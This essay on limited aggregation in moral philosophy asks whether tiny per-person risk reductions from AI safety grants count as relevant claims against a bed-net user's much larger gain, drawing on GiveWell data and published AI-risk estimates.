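# Tiny per-person risk reductions from AI safety work and the relevance threshold in limited aggregation

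## Claims, limited aggregation and a choice between two grants

Limited aggregation is a view in moral philosophy about whom to help when not everyone can be helped. It holds that many smaller harms can together outweigh one larger harm, but only if each smaller harm is serious enough on its own to be compared with the larger one. For example, enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. The view is also called partial aggregation. Philosophers developed it mainly through cases in which the helper knows exactly who will suffer what. Charitable donations, however, usually slightly lower the chance of death for each member of a group, and philosophers still disagree about how limited aggregation should handle such chances.

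The dispute is sharpest when an action changes the risk to each person by a tiny amount but affects a huge number of people. AI safety work, meaning research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm, is such a case. An AI catastrophe could kill almost everyone alive, but a single grant can change its probability only very slightly.

Suppose a funder has $10,000 and two ways to spend it. The money could buy bed nets against malaria for 3,600 people, and cut each user's risk of death by 1 in 1,800. Or it could go to AI safety work and cut the risk of death by one in a billion for each of the 8.3 billion people now living. Multiplying the number of people by the reduction in each one's probability of death gives the expected lives saved:

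- nets: 3,600 × 1/1,800 = 2
- AI safety work: 8,300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8.3, or about 8

Person by person, the ranking is reversed. A net improves its user's chance of survival roughly 556,000 times as much as the AI grant improves anyone's. The net users are among the 8.3 billion people the AI grant helps, but a gain of a billionth barely reduces their interest in the nets. These figures are stylised, and how closely real grants match them is an empirical question, but the philosophical problem doesn't depend on the answer.

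In this literature, a claim is one person's moral call on the helper, based on what that person stands to lose without help. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) holds that whether a person has a claim depends on whether the options differ in how well off they leave that person, and that two claims compete when no option satisfies both. The funder has only $10,000, so it cannot satisfy both the net users' claims to nets and everyone's claims to the AI work.

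Full aggregation permits summing all benefits and harms, however small. Its adherents will normally compare 8 with 2 and fund the AI work, but Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that a theory can sum everything and still favour the smaller total by giving extra weight to people whose prospects are worst. The opposite view, no aggregation, forbids any such sum and lets the funder compare only one person with one other person. This presumably favours the nets, since a net user has more to gain from a net than anyone has from the AI grant.

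### Why anyone would refuse to add

The usual starting point is the Transmitter Room, a case from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). During a World Cup match, equipment falls on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should not wait for the match to end, however many people are watching. But if the viewers' annoyance can be added together, the total for a large enough audience will exceed Jones's suffering, and anyone who accepts this sum has to leave him there until the match ends.

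An essay on the website Politika compares Jones's accident with a rescue at sea. A sailor can reach only one of two islands before the tide covers them, one with one person on it and the other with two. Most people's first thought is that the sailor should go to the two. So the number of people seems to matter when the harms are equal, but not when one side risks only a spoiled evening.

Some harms fall between those cases because they are unequal but all grave. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* describes a case of each of the three kinds. In Life for Headaches, the choice is between saving one person's life and sparing each member of a multitude a minor, passing headache, and Lazar would save the one no matter how large the multitude. In Life for Lives, the alternative is to save a hundred other people from death, and he would save the hundred. In Life for Legs, the alternative is to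 save the legs of some number of others, and he would save the legs if the number were high enough.

*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey of 532 people that gives some indication of how widely these reactions are shared, though it used paraplegia in place of lost legs. About 64 per cent of respondents thought that some number of paraplegias could outweigh one young adult's death but that no number of day-long mild headaches could. About 31 per cent thought that neither could, and only 4 per cent took the fully aggregative view that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve expects that people with an interest in the topic were overrepresented. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the pattern appeals to people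 beyond its few published defenders, but weak evidence about people outside the groups sampled.

Besides reactions to cases, there is support in John Rawls and Robert Nozick's complaint that adding up harms across people ignores the separateness of persons: each person lives only their own life, and no one experiences the total. A million people's headaches add up to a great deal of pain, but none of those people suffers anything worse than a headache, whereas the person who dies loses everything. Francis explains that letting the headaches outweigh the death because of their total misses what each individual faces.

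Taken by itself, this argument proves more than most of its supporters want. Nobody suffers the sum of a thousand lost legs either, or of a hundred deaths. John Taurek accepted this implication in a 1977 article and concluded that numbers do not count even between equal harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry illustrates this with a case drawn from his article. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and the lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. If each swimmer may object only on their own behalf, all six have the same objection, and a coin toss is the only procedure that gives everybody at least an even chance.

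One argument for saving the five doesn't require adding up their claims. With one swimmer on each rock, a coin toss would be right, so any of the five can object that tossing a coin now treats the other four as if they were not there. The lone swimmer's claim cancels only one of the five claims, and nothing cancels the rest. But this argument works only when the claims are equally strong. It doesn't help in Francis's example, where a million people will each break a left leg unless one person breaks both legs, and where refusing to aggregate looks plainly wrong. Anyone who wants to help the million and also to switch off the transmitter for Jones needs a rule that permits adding in the first case and forbids it in the second.

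Scanlon supplied the word that later writers use for the rule. His contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it, admits only single individuals' reasons for rejecting a principle, and yet in the same book he allowed the numbers on each side to count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, remarks that fitting the second idea into the first is a challenge for Scanlon. (In a recent paper, Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, concedes that his formulation of contractualism has serious problems, though he stands by the underlying idea that people should be able to justify their actions to one another.)

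Frances Kamm reached a similar conclusion with her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which excludes very small gains and losses from a decision when other people have far more at stake. Part of her reason is that weighing a sore throat in a choice about who lives is disrespectful to the person facing death, because it fails to take seriously what they stand to lose.

Alex Voorhoeve turned these ideas into an explicit procedure, the Aggregate Relevant Claims View, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). Most of the discussion now takes his version as its reference point, and philosophers are still developing it. Mann (2026) summarises a doctoral thesis that starts from Voorhoeve's account and defends the approach against its critics.

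Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve propose a view about what a person ought to do. Larry Temkin holds a corresponding view about which outcomes are better, but accepting one view doesn't require accepting the other. Curran illustrates the difference with a train that will run over an unconscious man unless a bystander stops it, which would make its passengers late. She is willing to grant that, with enough passengers, it may even be better overall if the train keeps going, but she holds that the bystander must still stop it. A defender of limited aggregation can likewise agree that 8 expected lives are a better prospect than 2 and still ask whether that settles where the money should go.

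### The Aggregate Relevant Claims View, step by step

In the compact form that Francis gives it, the procedure has four steps.

1. Each person whom help would spare a harm has a claim to that help, and the greater the harm, the stronger the claim.
2. Claims compete when the helper cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest single claim that competes with it. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and the helper leaves it out.
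4. The helper should choose the act that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

In Voorhoeve's own statement of the first step, a claim is also stronger the worse off the person would be without help. The example below omits this refinement, which makes no difference when everyone starts at the same level.

In a case from Voorhoeve, a manager in a public health system has a fixed budget that can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent some number of other young adults from becoming paraplegic. Suppose the claim against death has a strength of 100 and each claim against paraplegia has a strength of 40 (the numbers are only illustrative). Step 1 assigns these strengths. Under step 2, the claims compete because the budget covers only one programme. Step 3 compares one paraplegia with one death, and Voorhoeve judges paraplegia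 serious enough to be relevant. The manager therefore adds up the claims in step 4. Two claims against paraplegia total 80, which is less than 100, so the manager should save the life. Three total 120, so the manager should prevent the paraplegias.

Now replace the paraplegias with mild headaches, each with a strength of 0.001. A full aggregationist would switch to the headaches once there were more than 100,000 of them. Under the Aggregate Relevant Claims View, the manager compares a single headache with a death in step 3, finds the headache far too weak, and removes it before adding any claims together. A million headaches would total 1,000, ten times the strength of the claim against death, but they would still be excluded because step 3 always compares one person's claim with one other person's.

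Whether a headache counts also depends on the claims it competes with. If there were no dying patient and the manager had to choose between preventing headaches in one town and preventing equally bad headaches in another, every headache would count again. The choice therefore depends on the relevance threshold, which is the ratio of the weaker claim's strength to the stronger claim's below which the weaker claim drops out. Where to set this threshold, and by what test, is a separate question.

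Critics have asked whether the procedure merely produces the verdicts its defenders already wanted. John Halstead objected that an aggregative and a non-aggregative principle can be combined in endlessly many ways, and that any such combination is ad hoc without an independent justification. Voorhoeve answers that each principle expresses a real demand. The equal worth of each person's well-being supports adding claims up, while the separateness of persons supports comparing them one by one. On his view, the helper should maximise the total within the limit set by one-by-one comparison. He also argues that a good principle should explain confident judgements about cases and fit with deeper ideals, so agreement with those judgements is part of the support for it. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the view dependent on those judgements, which concern people whose fate is certain.

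### Where the procedure falls silent

The manager knew that the patient would die without treatment. The funder has no such knowledge about any net user, let alone about any particular beneficiary of the AI grant. The funder therefore can't yet give a usable answer to the question in Step 1, which is how large a harm help would spare each person.

If the step is read literally, claims depend on what would in fact happen, and a funder who has to decide today cannot act on them because nobody knows those facts. On average, the nets would save the lives of about two of the 3,600 net users. Those two would have full-strength claims against death and the other 3,598 would have no claim to protection from death, but no one can tell which two. If the danger from AI is a single catastrophe that would kill everyone together, then almost certainly the AI grant makes no difference and nobody has a claim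 to it, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that all 8.3 billion people do.

The opposite reading ignores the odds and treats every chance of death as if it were death. Then 8.3 billion full-strength claims are weighed against 3,600, and the AI grant wins by more than two million to one. It would win by the same margin even if it lowered each person's risk by only one in a trillion. Lazar calls this kind of reasoning absurd. Driving to the shops carries a very low probability of killing an innocent person, but nobody thinks the reason against driving is as strong as if the death were certain.

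Voorhoeve states in a note that he is considering only decisions under certainty, so none of this shows that he made a mistake. Francis infers that the view, as it stands, yields no useful verdict when one side of a choice faces only a risk. Anyone who wants to apply it to the two grants must first add an account of how a chance of death counts.

Curran discusses a choice similar to the funder's. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or he can fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people, which comes to 50 expected lives. Arthur's patients are sure to die without his help, whereas a bed net user helped by the funder's $10,000 gets only a chance of benefiting. An account of risk therefore has to deal with chances of 1 in 1,800 as well as one in a billion.

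Philosophers measure claims in two main ways. The ex ante view measures each person's claim by how much an act changes that person's expected well-being. On this view, 3,600 people have a claim to the nets, each based on a 1-in-1,800 increase in their chance of survival.

Someone who takes the ex post view considers the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever the victims turn out to be, and discounts those harms by their improbability. For the same nets, this means considering about two deaths, of people nobody can yet identify.

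Each view has several versions, and limited aggregation alone does not determine which one to use. If the AI grant makes each person safer by one part in a billion, is one person's claim so weak compared with a net user's that the funder must disregard it, along with the other 8.3 billion like it?

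## How much risk a grant removes for each person

That depends partly on how big the two chances really are, and so far both figures are assumptions. For a net user, 1 in 1,800 is close to what the evidence supports. For the AI grant, one in a billion is a guess, and other assumptions give figures more than ten times smaller or a hundred times larger.

### What a bed net does for its user

The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes the calculations behind its grants, including those to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets for mass distribution. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (last updated September 2025) gives the cost of providing a net as about $6. For the 2022–2024 grants, saving a life with nets cost $5,500 on average.

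GiveWell has since approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the money will buy 92 million nets and avert about 67,000 deaths. Only about 46 million of the nets are additional, mainly because the Global Fund, an international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have bought some. Dividing the grant by these figures gives $6 per additional net and about $4,100 per death averted.

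To work out how much safer a net makes its user, we need the number of users as well as the cost per death averted. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025) gives the figures for an earlier grant of $41 million, also for the DRC. GiveWell expected the grant to provide about 7.9 million extra nets, and assumed that people would use 75 per cent of them, with 1.8 people under each. That would protect roughly 11 million more people. GiveWell expected the nets to avert the deaths of 6,600 children under five and about 2,000 older people. If the benefit is spread evenly over the 11 million, averting 8,600 deaths reduces each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,280 (arithmetic).

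That slightly overstates the nets' benefit. GiveWell then subtracts 20 per cent for factors specific to the grantee and another 12 per cent because its money may displace other funders' money. These adjustments raise the cost per life saved from about $4,800 ($41 million divided by 8,600) to about $6,800. At that cost, the grant saves about 6,000 people, or one for every 1,800 users. The stylised figure therefore matches this grant almost exactly.

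The 2026 grant appears to reduce each person's risk by more. With the same assumptions about use, 46 million additional nets protect about 62 million people, so averting 67,000 deaths reduces each person's risk of death by an average of 1 in 930. One reason is that GiveWell now estimates young children's yearly malaria mortality in the DRC at 0.88 per cent, compared with 0.55 per cent in the areas it expected the earlier grant to reach. But GiveWell had not finished its in-depth report on the new grant when it published these figures in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the 67,000 already allows for discounts like those above. An average reduction of between 1 in 900 and 1 in 1,800 seems a reasonable estimate.

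Averages understate the gain for the people who gain most. GiveWell calculates a young child's gain by multiplying the years of effective protection a net gives, the yearly risk of dying from malaria without one, and the fraction of that risk the net removes. The table does this for the $41 million grant, for Nigeria as modeled in *Against Malaria Foundation*, GiveWell's report on a December 2024 grant, and for Ituri, a province of the DRC with very high malaria mortality, using inputs from GiveWell (2026). The last column is arithmetic and leaves out the later discounts.

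| Campaign | Years of protection | Yearly malaria mortality, under five | Reduction from a net | Cut in a child's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, $41 million grant | 1.5 | 0.55% | 56% | about 1 in 220 |
| Nigeria | 1.2 | 0.68% | 55% | about 1 in 220 |
| Ituri | 1.5 | 1.1% | 50% | about 1 in 120 |

Older users gain far less. About 9 million of the 11 million people in the first campaign are five or over, and averting 2,000 deaths among them reduces each person's risk by roughly 1 in 4,600. Limited aggregation compares a claim with the strongest competing claim, so the figure to use for a campaign in Ituri is the young child's 1 in 120, which is about eight million times as large as one in a billion.

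Of these figures, the effect of nets has the best support. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a systematic review of studies in several countries to estimate that nets reduce a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56 per cent per year of effective protection, depending on location. GiveWell also compared children in a DRC household survey who were born just before and just after their province's net campaign. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower among children born in the year after a campaign, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher. This result alone doesn't rule out zero effect, but it is in the same direction as the trial results.

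Malaria mortality is harder to estimate, because records of causes of death are poor. For the $41 million grant, GiveWell's middle range for the yearly rate among young children runs from 0.22 to 0.88 per cent, a factor of four. The benefit to a child could therefore easily be less than half the best guess, or 50 per cent more. Even if the best guess were a thousand times too high, which is not a serious possibility, a net would still reduce one person's risk by far more than the AI grant does.

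*If contractualism, then AMF*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues for funding nets over work on extinction risks, and appeals to the "high probability of significant impact" of charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. A grant for nets does have a high probability of saving someone. If the deaths are independent of one another, nets for 3,600 people that save two lives on average have about an 86 per cent chance of saving at least one. But each user's own chance of being saved is low. Even in Ituri, the chance that a net saves a particular child's life is under 1 per cent.

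### What a grant to AI safety does for anyone

No trial can measure the effect of work against a catastrophe that has never happened. An estimate has to multiply three quantities instead:

1. the probability that an AI catastrophe will kill a person now alive;
2. the share of that probability that further safety work could remove;
3. the share of that removal that one grant buys.

Suppose the three numbers are 4 per cent, a quarter and one ten-millionth. Their product is one in a billion. The third number would be right for a $10,000 grant if removing the whole quarter cost $100 billion and every dollar did equal good.

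There are at least published estimates of something like the first quantity, and Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* collects several. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10 per cent. He gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2120, gave catastrophe a 20 per cent chance if it does, and multiplied the two. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10 per cent before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to AI causing "human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment".

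Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative in their chapter, which also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They also note that researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with minor changes in how the questions were framed. All three estimates are at least four years old, so none accounts for the capabilities AI systems have gained since.

An error in a fourth estimate shows how little there is to check such numbers against. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) attributed a 0.75 per cent probability of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Hazem corrected this almost six weeks after publication, after a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. The published figure was 33 times too low but could pass for a sceptical forecaster's opinion, whereas an error of that size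 in a malaria death rate would stand out at once.

These estimates still have to be converted into the probability that a person alive today dies, because disempowerment need not kill anyone and a catastrophe in 2110 would come too late to kill most of today's adults. Shulman and Thornley make the conversion for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. They combine Ord's estimates into a 17 per cent risk over a century, assume that the risk is the same in every decade, and get 1.85 per cent for the next one. They then multiply by 5/9, because they define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and expect the population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. After allowing for deaths from other causes, they estimate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade, about ten times the risk from car accidents.

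Applying the same method to Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI alone gives each person a risk of about 0.6 per cent over ten years and 2.3 per cent over forty, before allowing for other causes of death. The method is rough. Shulman and Thornley mention that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, and the calculation assumes that every existential catastrophe from AI kills billions. But if these figures are anywhere near right, AI threatens each person more than malaria threatens many net users. The risk reduction per person in the running example is tiny because $10,000 can remove so little of the threat.

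There is hardly any evidence about the second quantity, the effect of safety research. Hazem reports having less confidence in this input than in any other, and adds that nobody has measured it. Anyone who builds a model has to choose a number for it, and that choice largely determines the result.

One such model, in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, estimates that one additional career in the field averts 49 microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, which is a thousand times the reduction in the running example. The model starts with the current workforce of 350 people and assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person contributing less than the one before. The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple" and assumes that the initial risk from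 AI is above 20 per cent.

The figure of 49 microdooms depends heavily on the assumed size of the field. A logarithmic curve from zero to 20 points reproduces it. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses a field of about 2,000 people, a number its author heard in several separate conversations. If only the field size is changed to that number, the next career averts about 9 microdooms. The author concedes that all the numbers have "gigantic error bars".

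Suppose a career costs $4.5 million, or 30 years at $150,000 (an illustrative figure). A $10,000 grant then pays for 1/450 of a career. With the post's original inputs, the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 109 in a billion, or by about 19 in a billion if 2,000 people are already in the field. If the whole risk were only 0.75 per cent and safety work could remove all of it, the reduction would be 0.7 in a billion. If safety work could remove only a tenth of that risk, the reduction would be 0.07 in a billion. These figures are for the probability of catastrophe, so if a catastrophe would kill five people in nine, each person's own risk falls by only 5/9 as much.

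One in a billion falls within this range, but there is little else to support it. Current evidence can't show that a funder who starts from a different number is wrong.

A grant may also have no effect, or raise the risk. An average cut of one in a billion could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of funding work that lowers the risk by one in a million, with no effect otherwise. It could also be a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 3 in a billion and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 2 in a billion. The expected reduction is then 1.8 minus 0.8, or 1 in a billion. If the chance of lowering the risk were below 40 per cent instead, the grant would raise the risk on average.

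People who work on AI safety take seriously the possibility that some of this work does harm. The person who made the 2,000-person estimate expects some people's work to be net negative and remarks that everyone disagrees about whose. A speaker quoted in *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* worries that well-meant efforts to raise awareness of the danger may have helped accelerate AI progress. In the discussion of Hazem's post, one commenter would advise anyone who can't explain why AI safety work has done harm in the past, and how to avoid repeating it, against a career in the field.

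A grant for nets can also fail to reduce risk, because families may leave the nets unused or another funder might have paid for them anyway. GiveWell can roughly estimate these losses and subtract them, as it did to reach its figure of $6,800 per life. But for AI safety work, people can disagree even about whether the correction should raise or lower the estimate.

### Seconds, days and the break-even price

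Converting these small probabilities into expected time alive may make them easier to picture. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of death is worth about 1.3 seconds. A net user with 60 years left gains about 12 days from a reduction of 1 in 1,800, and a young child in Ituri with 60 years left gains six months from a reduction of 1 in 120.

The 1.3 extra seconds is an average of a tiny chance of gaining decades and a near-certainty of gaining nothing, so nobody actually receives it. Converting risk into expected time also changes the comparison slightly, because it counts the years each person stands to lose. Per person, the nets' lead grows from about 556,000 to one to about 833,000 to one. In total, the AI grant's lead shrinks from about 4.2 to one to about 2.8 to one, since 8.3 lives at 40 years each is 332 expected years and two lives at 60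 years each is 120.

The AI grant saves more lives on average only because the example assumes that $10,000 buys a one-in-a-billion cut in risk. That cut saves 8.3 lives on average. If nets save a life for $5,000, they do better than the AI grant once the cut costs more than 8.3 × $5,000, or $41,500. The table repeats this arithmetic with GiveWell's figures.

| Cost of saving a life with nets | Break-even price of a one-in-a-billion cut |
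|---|---|
| $3,700 (Ituri) | $30,700 |
| $4,100 (DRC, $276 million grant) | $34,200 |
| $5,000 (running example) | $41,500 |
| $5,500 (average, 2022–2024) | $45,700 |
| $6,800 (DRC, $41 million grant) | $56,400 |

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives an older and wider range of $3,000 to $8,000 per death averted, which widens the range of break-even prices to about $25,000 to $66,000. Counting years of life instead of lives, with the 40 and 60 years used above, lowers the break-even price in the running example from $41,500 to about $27,700. These adjustments matter much less than the uncertainty about AI, where plausible inputs differ by factors of ten or more.

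At the 2022–2024 average, averting one microdoom for less than about $46 million saves more expected lives than spending the same money on nets, provided that the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive. A $4.5 million career would beat nets if it averted more than a tenth of a microdoom. In the microdoom model, a career averts 9 or 49. If that is even roughly right, AI safety work saves far more expected lives for the same money, and a funder who still prefers nets needs a reason for not counting most of those lives.

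With the most pessimistic inputs above (a total risk of 0.75 per cent, a tenth of which safety work can remove), cutting each person's risk by one in a billion costs about $138,000. That is more than the break-even price in every row of the table. Full aggregation would then also favour nets, so the funder would choose nets whether or not a billionth of a life is a relevant claim.

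## When a claim is too small to count

If AI safety work saves more lives for the money, someone who accepts limited aggregation can defend funding the nets only by showing that the billions of tiny claims in favor of AI safety work are irrelevant. The main tests of relevance cover harms that are certain to happen, and the proposed tests for risks of death build on them.

### Three accounts of relevance

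On the simplest account, a claim counts in full if the ratio of its strength to that of the competing claim reaches a threshold. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, uses a version in which the two harms must be "close enough". He assumes that a lost arm is close enough to a death and a lost finger is close enough to a lost arm, but a lost finger is not close enough to a death.

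Suppose a young adult who dies loses 50 years of healthy life. Suppose also that paraplegia is as bad as losing 20 years of healthy life, a lost leg 5 years, a lost finger six months, and a mild headache a fifth of a day. As fractions of a death, these harms are 0.4, 0.1, 0.01 and about 1/91,000. With a threshold of 1/20, paraplegia and the lost leg count against a death, but the finger and the headache don't. With a threshold of 1/200, the finger counts too. The ratios alone give no reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

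Relevance could also come in degrees. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) describes a proposal by Alec Walen on which a claim gradually loses weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens, until it has none at the threshold. A headache might then count against both a lost fingertip and a lost finger, but weigh more against the fingertip.

Voorhoeve argues for a threshold from the premise that morality lets people favour their own interests to some extent. He imagines taking each person's place in turn, with as much concern for that person's own well-being as morality allows and only as much altruism as it requires. A claim is relevant if someone in that position could still put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, because others can then sympathise with their wish to press it.

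Under the resulting sacrifice test, a harm is relevant to another person's greater harm only if you may spare yourself the lesser harm rather than prevent the greater one. In Voorhoeve's illustration, a man is about to become paraplegic and a stranger has a fatal illness. Nobody is to blame for either threat, and the man's resources can avert only one. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but he has no duty to do it, so paraplegia is relevant to death. If he faced only a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so a headache is irrelevant to death.

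Lazar thinks that nobody has a duty to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, so a lost leg passes the test as well. A lost finger is less clear. Voorhoeve and Lazar both assume, for the sake of their examples, that it fails. Most people would probably agree, but anyone who thinks morality can't demand a permanent injury will not. Lazar also warns that the test is about giving up a benefit to yourself, such as treatment that would save your finger, and not the harsher question of whether you must cut off a healthy finger.

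Lazar argues that the test settles what a third party should do even when there are a million headaches, because you can't complain when others pass over a claim you would have had to give up yourself. The same is true of everyone else with a headache, so adding more headaches creates no complaint.

A full aggregationist can reply that each person's duty to give way came from comparing one headache with one death, which leaves open what to do about a million headaches. John Halstead similarly objected that the test presupposes one-to-one comparison. Voorhoeve accepts that the test doesn't justify such comparison. He uses it to explain, for people who already see some merit in comparing claims one by one, which failures to satisfy the strongest claim are especially serious. Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, likewise holds that the test only sorts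 claims into relevant and irrelevant, and that ignoring the irrelevant ones needs a further argument.

Kamm's thought that counting a sore throat is disrespectful to someone facing death could serve as a test of relevance. In her case, which Tomlin cites, a helper can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. The test would exclude a headache too, and presumably a lost finger.

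Kamm and Voorhoeve disagree about paraplegia. According to Tomlin, Kamm thinks it disrespectful to attend to people facing paraplegia while someone else dies, but not to attend to people facing quadriplegia. Voorhoeve notes that her verdict on paraplegia may vary with the context of the decision. If paraplegia is too small to count against a death, losing a leg must be too.

| Harm compared with a death | Bare ratio, threshold 1/20 | Sacrifice test | Disrespect test |
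|---|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Lost finger | Irrelevant | Probably irrelevant | Probably irrelevant |
| Lost leg | Relevant | Relevant | Probably irrelevant |
| Paraplegia | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant, at least in some contexts |

The sacrifice test is easier to use. Most people have some view about what they must give up for a stranger, but it is hard to tell whether counting a harm would be disrespectful without first deciding whether the harm is big enough to count. Philosophers also disagree about what respect requires. Curran distinguishes two readings. On the stricter one, the helper must not consider the weaker claims at all. The milder one only forbids using them as part of the reason for refusing the stronger claim, so a headache can still count in a choice between two other options.

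### Why nobody names a number

None of these authors gives a number for the threshold. Mann sets the question aside, and Tomlin uses the terms "severe impairment" and "mild impairment" so that his arguments don't depend on which actual conditions are relevant to which.

They have good reason to be cautious. People disagree about how much morality demands, so they will also disagree about where the sacrifice test puts the threshold. Philosophers also don't agree on a unit for the strength of a claim. Voorhoeve gives extra weight to people who would be worse off without help, and Lazar leaves room to discount the interests of people responsible for their own plight. Even with an agreed unit, judgements about cases can only show that the threshold lies somewhere between one harm and another.

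On the invented figures, someone who counts a leg against a death but not a finger has a threshold between 1/100 and 1/10. Kamm's verdict on paraplegia would put hers above 4/10. Anyone who excludes headaches needs a threshold above 1/91,000. Even a threshold that low would exclude one person's claim to the AI grant, which is only about 1/556,000 as strong as a net user's, if chances of death can be compared by size in the way that harms that are certain to occur can.

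The comparison also assumes that the threshold is the same ratio for small claims as for large ones, which the sacrifice test does not guarantee. A person must put up with a day's headache to save a stranger's life, but it is less obvious that they must put up with one second of headache to spare a stranger a day of it, even though the ratio between the two harms, 1/86,400, is nearly the same as in the first case.

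### From a headache to a death in small steps

Wherever the threshold lies, a series of intermediate harms can connect a headache to a death. With a threshold of 1/20 and the invented figures, a headache that takes away a fifth of a day is relevant to a loss of 4 days. That loss is relevant to a loss of 80 days, which is relevant to a loss of 1,600 days, which is relevant to death. A stricter threshold of 1/2 only lengthens the chain from four steps to 17.

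This is consistent so far. Each village on a road can be within walking distance of the next even if the first is not within walking distance of the last. The sequence objection becomes serious when the helper adds up claims. Suppose, as Voorhoeve does for the sake of argument, that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death and that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia. It seems to follow that a billion lost fingers outweigh a death, which the view denies. With more steps, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that enough headaches outweigh a death.

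Defenders reply that "ought to be chosen over" need not be transitive. Tomlin shows that even utilitarians should accept this. Suppose you can give some good to one of three candidates, and everyone else would be happier overall if A got it rather than B, and if B got it rather than C. But C would be so miserable about losing to A in particular that C should get it when the choice is between those two. You should then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

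A utilitarian can restore a consistent ordering by saying that giving the good to A and upsetting C is a different option from giving it to A when C isn't a candidate. Tomlin points out that defenders of limited aggregation can do the same, by treating "save the fingers and let someone die" as a different option from "save the fingers and let people become paraplegic". The dispute is then about which differences matter morally. This reply works for claims about what to do, but Larry Temkin's version is about which outcomes are better, so he has to deny that "better than" is transitive, which is a much larger concession.

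Another possible reply is that no finite series of harms leads from a headache to a death with each relevant to the next. Mann mentions this possibility but sets it aside. The arithmetic above rules it out if the threshold is a bare ratio and there are harms of every size in between. For the reply to work, some harms would have to differ in kind from lesser ones, for example by involving the loss of something that no number of lesser goods can replace.

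The objection is harder to answer when it concerns only one person's loss. The pleasure of an ice cream is surely relevant to the loss of one second of a stranger's life. If it is relevant to the loss of some number of seconds, one more second could hardly make it irrelevant. Repeating this step often enough makes the ice cream relevant to the loss of the stranger's whole life. This version doesn't depend on adding up claims or on whether choices are transitive, so the replies above don't answer it.

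Anyone who believes in a threshold has to say that one of these steps fails, even if nobody can tell which. Other vague boundaries work the same way, since no single second turns a short wait into a long one. There may also be less arbitrary places for the break, because some goals are all or nothing, such as living to see a child born. And if a claim's weight fades gradually, as Walen proposes, crossing the threshold makes hardly any difference.

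Some critics would keep the steps and give up the judgement about headaches. They argue that nobody can imagine numbers large enough to make that judgement reliable. Mann answers them in a chapter of her thesis. Their objection applies as much to judgements about 8.3 billion people as to the one about headaches.

### Three options

The chain also causes trouble when all its members are available at once. In a case from Mann, a helper can do only one of three things:

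- save one person from premature death;
- save 100 people from serious injury;
- save 1,000,000 people from headaches.

Mann assumes that a serious injury is relevant to a death and a headache is relevant to a serious injury, but a headache is not relevant to a death. She also assumes that 100 injuries outweigh a death and 1,000 headaches outweigh an injury. When the options are compared in pairs, the injuries beat the death, the headaches beat the injuries, and the death beats the headaches, so every option loses to another.

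Voorhoeve measures each claim against the strongest claim that competes with it anywhere in the choice. Because someone could die, the headaches are irrelevant, and the helper should prevent the 100 injuries. If saving the dying person became impossible, the headaches would count again, and the helper should prevent them instead. Critics find this perplexing because a helper who doesn't know whether the dying person can be saved has reason to find out, despite already knowing that they won't save that person either way.

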